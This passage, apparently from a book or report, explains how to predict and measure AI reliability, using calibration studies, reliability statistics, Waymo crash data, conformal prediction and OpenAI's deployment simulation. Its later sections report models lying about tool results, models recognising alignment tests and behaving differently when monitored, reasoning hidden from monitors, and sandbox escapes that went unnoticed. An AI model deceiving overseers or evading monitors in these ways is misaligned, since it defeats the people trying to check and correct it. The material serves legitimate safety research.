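In 2024 Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also wrote *Predictable artificial intelligence*, reported in *Nature* that larger language models, and those with more training in following instructions, had become less reliable. The models came from older GPT and LLaMA families, so the accuracy results are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues also reported that how difficult people thought a question was gave a good indication of whether a model would answer it correctly, but that people made poor use of this when deciding which answers to reject.

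Later experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues also summarise, suggest a reason. People judged the AI as they would a person. They stopped trusting it after it got an easy question wrong and trusted it too much after it got a hard one right, although neither result revealed much about its real strengths. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as always giving a probability of 0.5, while a well-calibrated predictor would have scored 0.15. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Many people then gave the AI either every task or none.

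People may not notice that they are predicting badly. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict how a program would classify the sentiment of sentences, and asked them how predictable the program seemed. The correlation between feeling able to predict it and doing so correctly was only 0.05. When the researchers made the program more random, participants predicted less accurately but felt just as confident. Heatmap explanations made the program seem more predictable than bar charts of the same information did, without improving the predictions.

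After Schuff and colleagues allowed for trust and other factors, people who found the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while those who trusted it more made worse ones. Still, a shop manager's feeling of knowing the refund assistant well is weak evidence that the manager can predict it. The manager could easily test this by writing down a forecast for each of a hundred messages and comparing the forecasts with the results.

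### How well models predict themselves

Many learned systems can estimate the probability that their answers are right. In the data-formatting experiment, the GPT-3 models' estimates had Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122, slightly better than the separate program's scores of 0.125 to 0.144. But a model must run to produce these estimates, while the separate program could reject a task before the model ran. Zhou and colleagues also point out that post-training can make a model's estimates much less accurate. If developers train one model both to do a job and to forecast its success, improving at one may make it worse at the other.

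A model's answers may also help someone predict its other decisions. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026) tested whether a single number could predict those decisions. The study gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case came with 16 questions. Three were about how likely something was, and 13 required a decision, such as whether to recommend the test or take a bet at given odds.

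They then treated all 16 answers as signs of one underlying degree of belief, *z*, between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assumed that

log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(*z*), with β above zero,

where the log-odds of a probability *q* is log(*q* / (1 − *q*)). A stronger belief thus always makes "yes" more likely. After fitting α and β for each question, they took new cases, inferred *z* from the answers about likelihood, and used it to predict the decisions. They also did the reverse.

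The researchers measured success with a ranking score, the share of pairs that a predictor puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. In the best of them, the model's answer to one direct question about the probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent. For instance, they often needed a higher probability before acting when the researchers described the decision as a bet, even though the odds made it equivalent to the other versions.

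This is encouraging for anyone trying to predict what a capable model will do, at least on questions with two possible answers, but it doesn't show that the model will be right. If the refund assistant puts the chance that a parcel arrived on time at 80 per cent, the shop can probably predict that the assistant will pay, but the parcel may still have been late.

The belief can also change from run to run. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models gave depended on which line of reasoning they followed. Answers from one run still helped predict decisions in another, but generally less than answers from the same run did.

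### Outside predictors

A separate predictor can learn from a record of what a system got right and wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* describes a method called ADeLe, which first rates each question on 18 scales for how much it demands of abilities such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. A refund query that only requires checking two dates would be rated differently from one that requires the assistant to reconcile three emails with the shop's policy. A conventional machine-learning program then learns which combinations of demands a given model can handle.

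Zhou and colleagues report results for 15 models on 20 sets of test questions. On new questions from familiar kinds of task, ADeLe had an average ranking score of 0.84, and its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1 percentage point. On kinds of task missing from its training data, it scored 0.81 and was off by about 2 points. A language model with 8 billion weights that the researchers fine-tuned to make the same forecasts matched ADeLe's ranking score on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar ones, it scored 0.79 and its probabilities were off by 7.5 points. The demand profiles therefore seem most useful for predicting performance on unfamiliar kinds of task.

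How long a task would take a human expert is also a good guide to whether an agent will succeed at it. But knowing that a task is hard is not enough to predict which attempts at it will fail. Some developers build monitors that follow an agent's work and try to predict failure early enough for someone to step in. Published ranking scores for these monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues showed in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (October 2026) that a predictor can get similar scores without looking at the attempt.

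In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easier task a 0.1 risk of failure and every attempt at the harder one a 0.9 risk. Matching each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes makes 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. The other 18 are ties, because both attempts were at the same task, and each tie counts as half. The ranking score is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

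In the large collections of attempts studied, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs came from different tasks or different models. On one collection, a predictor that used only past failure rates scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. Early in an attempt, real monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, and predictors that used the model's internal activity did no better. The signal was stronger later in an attempt and for weaker agents. Among 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

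Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded attempts to test how useful such forecasts were. On one set of tasks, stopping attempts that seemed to be failing would have increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor had a within-task score of about 0.84 to 0.93. Forecasts of task difficulty were already useful. With a limit of 2 million tokens, a policy that chose tasks by their expected success and token use solved 162, compared with 53 for one that took them in turn. The policy had the advantage of recorded data on each task's average token use, so a new system would probably gain less.

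Most of this evidence comes from programming, but the researchers found that task difficulty could produce similarly high scores in simulated customer service, including retail. For the refund assistant, this suggests that the shop should decide when a message arrives whether to involve staff, and not rely on a monitor to detect early that a conversation is going wrong.

How much such a decision can help with gift returns depends on why the assistant gets 10 per cent of them wrong. The shop can find out by running a sample of gift returns through the assistant several times each. If the assistant fails on the same ones every time, a better predictor could learn to identify them in advance and leave the rest to the assistant. If it fails on each return about once in ten runs, no forecast made from the message alone can tell which conversations will go wrong.

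## How much confidence testing can give

The shop could measure the assistant's failure rate on a sample of gift returns, but a measured rate always has a margin of error, which is easiest to forget when a test goes well. If the assistant handles 10,000 test messages without a mistake, its measured failure rate is zero, but it may still fail hundreds of times a month.

### What a clean test shows

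Suppose the assistant fails on each message with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a month with a million messages. A single failure in those tests would raise the limit to about 474 a month. An assistant that would make 200 wrong refunds a month would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in seven. To lower the limit to ten failures a month, the shop would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

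Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit. That claim would also require a view of how likely different rates were before the test began.

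More confidence requires more tests. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, we can be 99 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 4.6/*n*. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives 4,600 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 at this confidence, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

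### When the limit is wrong

The 3/*n* limit assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble live use, that someone notices every failure, and that the system doesn't change afterwards.

Tests can be less independent than they look. If a supplier writes 100 complaints and has a language model rephrase each one 100 times, the supplier has 10,000 tests, but the assistant may treat all versions of a complaint alike. In the worst case the shop has learned about only 100 cases, and the limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that once an assessor allows for correlation, more tests without a failure can eventually reduce confidence in a limit, because near-identical tests would also produce a very long run without failures. This did not happen in the paper's example of a reactor protection system,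 which the assessor thought 70 per cent likely to have no faults.

Tests can also leave out some kinds of message. Suppose 1 per cent of live messages are in a language that the testers didn't include, and the assistant gets half of them wrong. It will make 5,000 errors in a million messages, however many tests it has passed. Littlewood stresses that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and in 2000 he knew of no way to use tests in one environment to calculate how reliable the product would be in another. A test set that was representative in November may not be in January, when customers return gifts.

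If the person or program judging the tests notices only half of the failures, 10,000 tests with no reported failure are consistent with up to 600 failures in a million messages, rather than 300. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, clean results put no limit on how often that failure happens. τ-bench's database check, for example, can't detect when an agent issues a return without the customer's confirmation.

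Finally, the limit applies only to the tested system. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the tests since the last repair, because a bad repair could make the program worse by any amount. By this rule, a shop that changes one line of the assistant's instructions after 10,000 clean tests has to start counting again from zero.

### One failure in a billion hours

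In civil aviation, the usual requirement for a catastrophic failure is a rate below one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems.

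They then ask what a clean test shows to someone with no earlier opinion of the system. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running another thousand without failure, but only a 9 per cent chance of running another ten thousand. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first need to observe a billion, which would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even 1,000 copies running continuously would need more than a century.

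Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would wait to see a failure. They take a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

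Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood cites data showing that about a third of the faults in large IBM systems would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend of improvement in one experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

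Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. The refund assistant is closer to this case than a flight controller is, since the shop can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. The shop will probably find it harder to write realistic messages and judge the answers than to run the conversations. Butler and Finelli also note that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

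### How aircraft are certified anyway

Western aviation regulators deal with this problem by not asking developers to show statistically that software is free of dangerous design faults. Developers must instead show that they followed demanding practices, currently those in the guidance document DO-178C (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). Littlewood quotes an admission in an earlier edition that the available methods could not estimate the probability of remaining software errors with enough confidence. He agrees that good practice is necessary but objects that nobody has shown that it is enough for a rate of one in a billion.

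*Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, as conceding that the authority could not establish some things about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

Littlewood acknowledges that the later safety record of civil aircraft has largely vindicated such judgements. But that record was available only after the aircraft had flown for years. Expert judgement has also failed badly. Littlewood cites the Ariane 5 rocket, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) add the Boeing 737 MAX in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

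Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good development and, separately, for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for this partly because each protection system needs only moderate reliability, with other layers of defence behind it. At Sizewell B, experts decided that the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the original target of one in 10,000. A reassessment of the safety case for the whole plant showed that the lower reliability was good enough.

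### Using what engineers know beforehand

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the aviation approach gives engineers reasons to think a design contains no dangerous faults, even before testing, if they have understood it, traced each requirement into the code and verified the result. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine this prior confidence with test results without assuming more than the engineers know.

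Let P be the probability, before testing, that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have some, let *x* be the chance that it would nevertheless pass the test. After a clean test, the chance that it will run for another *k* periods of the same length without failing is

(P + (1 − P)*x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor conservatively uses the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. With P at 0.9, the chance of surviving one more period is at least 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone who started with no opinion. The chance of surviving five more periods is at least 94 per cent.

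Engineers can therefore build up confidence in stages, which they call bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new aircraft type has few planes in service in its first year, so the manufacturer needs confidence in only about 100,000 hours of operation. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support this. Safe flying in the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on.

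The fleet must not grow too fast, though. If P is 0.9 and the number of vehicles stays the same, two months without a mishap support confidence in the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, Bishop and colleagues calculate that a first year without a mishap supports confidence in only about another year and a half, because the larger fleet accumulates the same amount of operation sooner. The argument no longer holds after any mishap caused by the system, because the mishap shows that the system has a dangerous fault.

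Everything depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. Strigini (2025) gives a calculation that shows how much a little doubt matters. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap on a mission is one in 10 million, but that if they are wrong it could be one in 100. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent chance that the engineers are wrong.

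A good track record also builds a strong prior only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous products, the expected chance of success on the next is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes out of eight, all on products similar to the new one. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

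Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this kind of argument applies to systems containing machine learning, because trained weights don't supply the reasons needed to justify the prior. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a self-driving car for public roads is free of faults. They see more hope for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a mine or factory, because engineers can verify the monitor with conventional methods.

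This doubt seems justified for the refund assistant. Its supplier may have released eight earlier models, but it can count them as eight successes only if it knows that none had a dangerous fault. Clean tests of the assistant are still evidence, but *n* of them mostly support only an upper bound of 3/*n* on its failure rate.

### What driving records can settle

Self-driving cars provide the largest public test of a learned system in operation. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, asked how many miles would show that such cars were as safe as human drivers, who in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is the 3/*n* limit turned round:

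3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

Strigini (2021) restates this as 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if some deaths occurred during testing, would take about 5 billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues recalculated the first figure with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need only 69 million miles. One who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million, more than the original estimate.

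These distances once seemed out of reach, but Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers the first 56.7 million. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found significantly fewer crashes than for human drivers in three categories: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or worse. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 per cent reduction in the last category.

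Waymo has since applied the same methods to the longer record. Its published rates imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at human rates | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

The differences are too large to be luck. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The study is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), and its results become less certain when the data are divided into smaller groups. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo did slightly worse than human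 drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

The miles are much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles and about three over 271.3 million. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would fall just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars match that rate. The national rate is also a poor standard for taxis that drive mostly in cities.

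It is also uncertain whether Waymo has fewer crashes of some kinds than human drivers. It had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, where 13 would be expected at human rates, but the difference could be chance. The figures also compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, in cities with little snow. Nobody can calculate such rates for other companies, because only Waymo's mileage is available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars have, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often they crash.

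A good average can also hide a rare and serious fault. Cruise's estimate for the fault behind its San Francisco crash went as low as once in 100 million miles. A fault that rare would have a 57 per cent chance of never appearing in 56.7 million miles.

The miles also come from a changing system, since Waymo has altered its software and moved into new cities. Zhao and colleagues show that even slight doubt about whether old evidence still applies can require many more miles of testing. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the confident assessor above. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 per cent it needs another 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new version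 of the software.

More evidence from the old conditions can't make up for that doubt. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean scenarios under the old conditions raised confidence about the new conditions from 84 to 90 per cent, and further scenarios would have added very little.

### Conformal prediction

All these methods estimate how often a system fails overall. Conformal prediction lets the system give a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses past cases to attach a guarantee to the next set it gives.

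Suppose the refund assistant gives a probability to each of three decisions: pay, decline, or ask for more information. The shop takes nine past cases in which staff have established the right decision. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to that decision, so a high score means the assistant was badly wrong. In order, the scores are

0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65, 0.80.

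For an 80 per cent guarantee, the shop takes the eighth score, 0.65. The assistant then answers with the set of all decisions that score 0.65 or less, which are those it gives a probability of at least 35 per cent. If the assistant gives "pay" 85 per cent, the set contains only "pay" and the assistant can go ahead. If it gives "pay" 50 per cent and "decline" 40 per cent, the set contains both and the message goes to staff.

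The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case is like the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth old score, in which case the set contains the right decision. This holds even if the assistant's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces larger sets. With 999 past cases, the shop could use the 950th score for a 95 per cent guarantee.

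The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Its guarantee also applies only to the average across all cases. Suppose the sets contain the right decision for 97 per cent of ordinary returns but only 57 per cent of gifts. If gifts make up 5 per cent of returns, the average is 95 per cent, as guaranteed. If they rise to 40 per cent in January, the average falls to 81 per cent.

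Part of the guarantee still holds after such a shift. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Here that distance is 0.35, so coverage could not fall below 60 per cent. This limit is of little use to the shop, which can't know the distance in advance anyway.

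The shop can do better if it knows what kind of shift to expect. If it calibrates gifts and ordinary returns separately, each group gets its own 95 per cent guarantee, which holds even if their proportions change. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) extends this to groups that overlap, such as gifts and orders from abroad, and to families of shifts that the user specifies beforehand. But if the right decision for a given message changes, as when the shop extends its returns period, regrouping the old cases will not restore the guarantee.

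Another approach adjusts the threshold during use, loosening it after each set that misses the right answer and tightening it slightly after each one that contains it. Over a long enough period, this brings the share of sets containing the right answer close to the target, even if the data keep changing. But the shop has to find out the right decision after each case, and the method gives no guarantee for any particular customer. Needlessly large sets in February can offset a run of misses in January, but by then the customers with gifts have already had the wrong answer.

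## Forecasting how often a released model will misbehave

A developer can make its tests resemble live use by taking test cases from users' conversations with its previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and later checked the forecasts against real conversations.

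### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations and cuts each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
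4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer fixes a grader, which is a language model with written instructions for recognising it. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast, and the developer freezes it.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

When its supplier offers a new model, the shop could similarly replay last month's messages and count the wrong refunds before switching. This simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how customers would react to that reply. In early experiments at OpenAI, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

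Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For the main test, they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate, and nine of misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic through the programming interface that a shop would use to build an assistant.

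### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
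| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

Deployment simulation usually predicted correctly whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. OpenAI already tested its models on "Challenging Prompts", real messages it had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. Across three releases, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparable categories. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the selected prompts did so for seven. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation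 was right for 20 of 27 and the selected prompts for 16.

Selected prompts can mislead because they show how a model handles difficult cases but not how common such cases are. On selected prompts about violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for GPT-5. In real use, however, the rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. The simulation had forecast a fall from 26 to 14.

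The forecast and actual rates were also close overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Over 60 pairs of rates (20 categories in three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so anyone who knows which are common can get a high correlation without foreseeing any change.

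A stricter test compares the method with a baseline which assumes that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than this baseline, but the results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule gives most weight to large errors on common behaviours, so the two worst errors, on calculator hacking and untrue statements, outweighed the success with tool results.

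The simulation came closer to the true rate than the no-change assumption did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fairly constant bias, which matters most when the true rate hardly changes. This finding is of limited use to a developer, who can't tell beforehand which rates are about to change.

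Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made after its release. The team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and filed a revised set on 20 April, the day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, which made deployment simulation look worse in both comparisons.

### Two sources of error

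A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, this time on GPT-5.4's own conversations. If *f* is the original forecast, *g* is the rate in this second simulation and *a* is the actual rate, then

*f* / *a* = (*f* / *g*) × (*g* / *a*).

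The first ratio reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same in *f* and *g*. The second reflects how faithful the simulation is, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same in *g* and *a*. The two errors can partly cancel. If the old conversations make a behaviour look 1.4 times as common as it is and the simulation halves that estimate, the forecast is 0.7 times the actual rate.

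The largest errors came mostly from inaccurate simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, which should improve future forecasts, but the evidence so far comes from before the fix. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to know whether a predicted big increase is real.

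Rates also vary while the same model is in use, so one number can't fully describe a release. The median week-to-week variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases, although the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI sometimes edited the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the weekly variation came from users. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from long periods, and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

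### Models that recognise a test

A model is also less likely to recognise a realistic conversation as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations but only 0.1 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every test, the developer will measure 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the real rate. If it takes only 5 per cent of replayed conversations to be tests, the developer will measure about 0.96 per cent.

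Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation was a test and had monitors read its written reasoning.

| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning about how others will oversee or judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
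| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model will deceive people or undermine their control, and tests for reward hacking check whether it will exploit flaws in how it is scored. The copies also identified at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary ability tests as tests, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

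A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way in it. In the alignment tests, though, the monitors more often judged that reasoning about being tested had influenced what the model did. A low rate of misbehaviour in a hand-written alignment test is therefore weak evidence about real use, at least for a model like GPT-5.2. Replayed conversations avoid most of this problem, as long as the simulation adds no clues that it is a test.

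### Agents and public data

An agent is harder to simulate because it acts on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, that have changed since the conversation took place. The developer can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems instead, because it might do the damage that the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results, and network services that it could read but not change. A separate model was then shown the real and simulated versions of each task and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time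 when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

To test realism, the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in the real tasks. They then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. They did not report whether this forecast was correct, so the agent version has not yet been shown to predict misaligned behaviour.

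Outsiders have no access to a company's conversations. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own recent data. About 64 per cent of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category.

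Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that this substitute works much less well for behaviour connected with agents. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work, and in about two-thirds of the conversations sampled the user sent no more than two messages. An independent auditor could use WildChat for a rough forecast of a chatbot's behaviour, but should be wary of using it for the refund assistant.

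### What the graders can see

Some of the 20 categories depend on the model's reasoning. For example, a grader can tell that a model stated something it believed to be false only if that belief appears in its written reasoning. Outsiders usually can't see that reasoning, so Williams and colleagues repeated the WildChat forecasts of misaligned behaviour without it. The average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

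The reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

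A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

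AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted environments meant to contain them) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

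These results show what models can do when asked, but not how often they hide anything in ordinary use. Solving a mathematics problem silently is also different from planning a deception silently. But 凤凰网 adds that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, which bears directly on forecasting.

Deployment simulation has no built-in way to detect such a problem. It uses the same graders before and after release, so if a new model stops writing down that it is guessing, both the forecast and the measured rate will fall. The two could agree closely while the true rate rises. Williams and colleagues list this loss of visible reasoning among the method's limitations. A developer could guard against it by also checking some replies without relying on the model's written reasoning, for example by comparing the model's claims about its tools with the tools'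 records.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Replaying conversations can measure only what happens often enough to show up in the sample. OpenAI puts the lower limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate rarer failures by measuring how close each test message comes to causing one.

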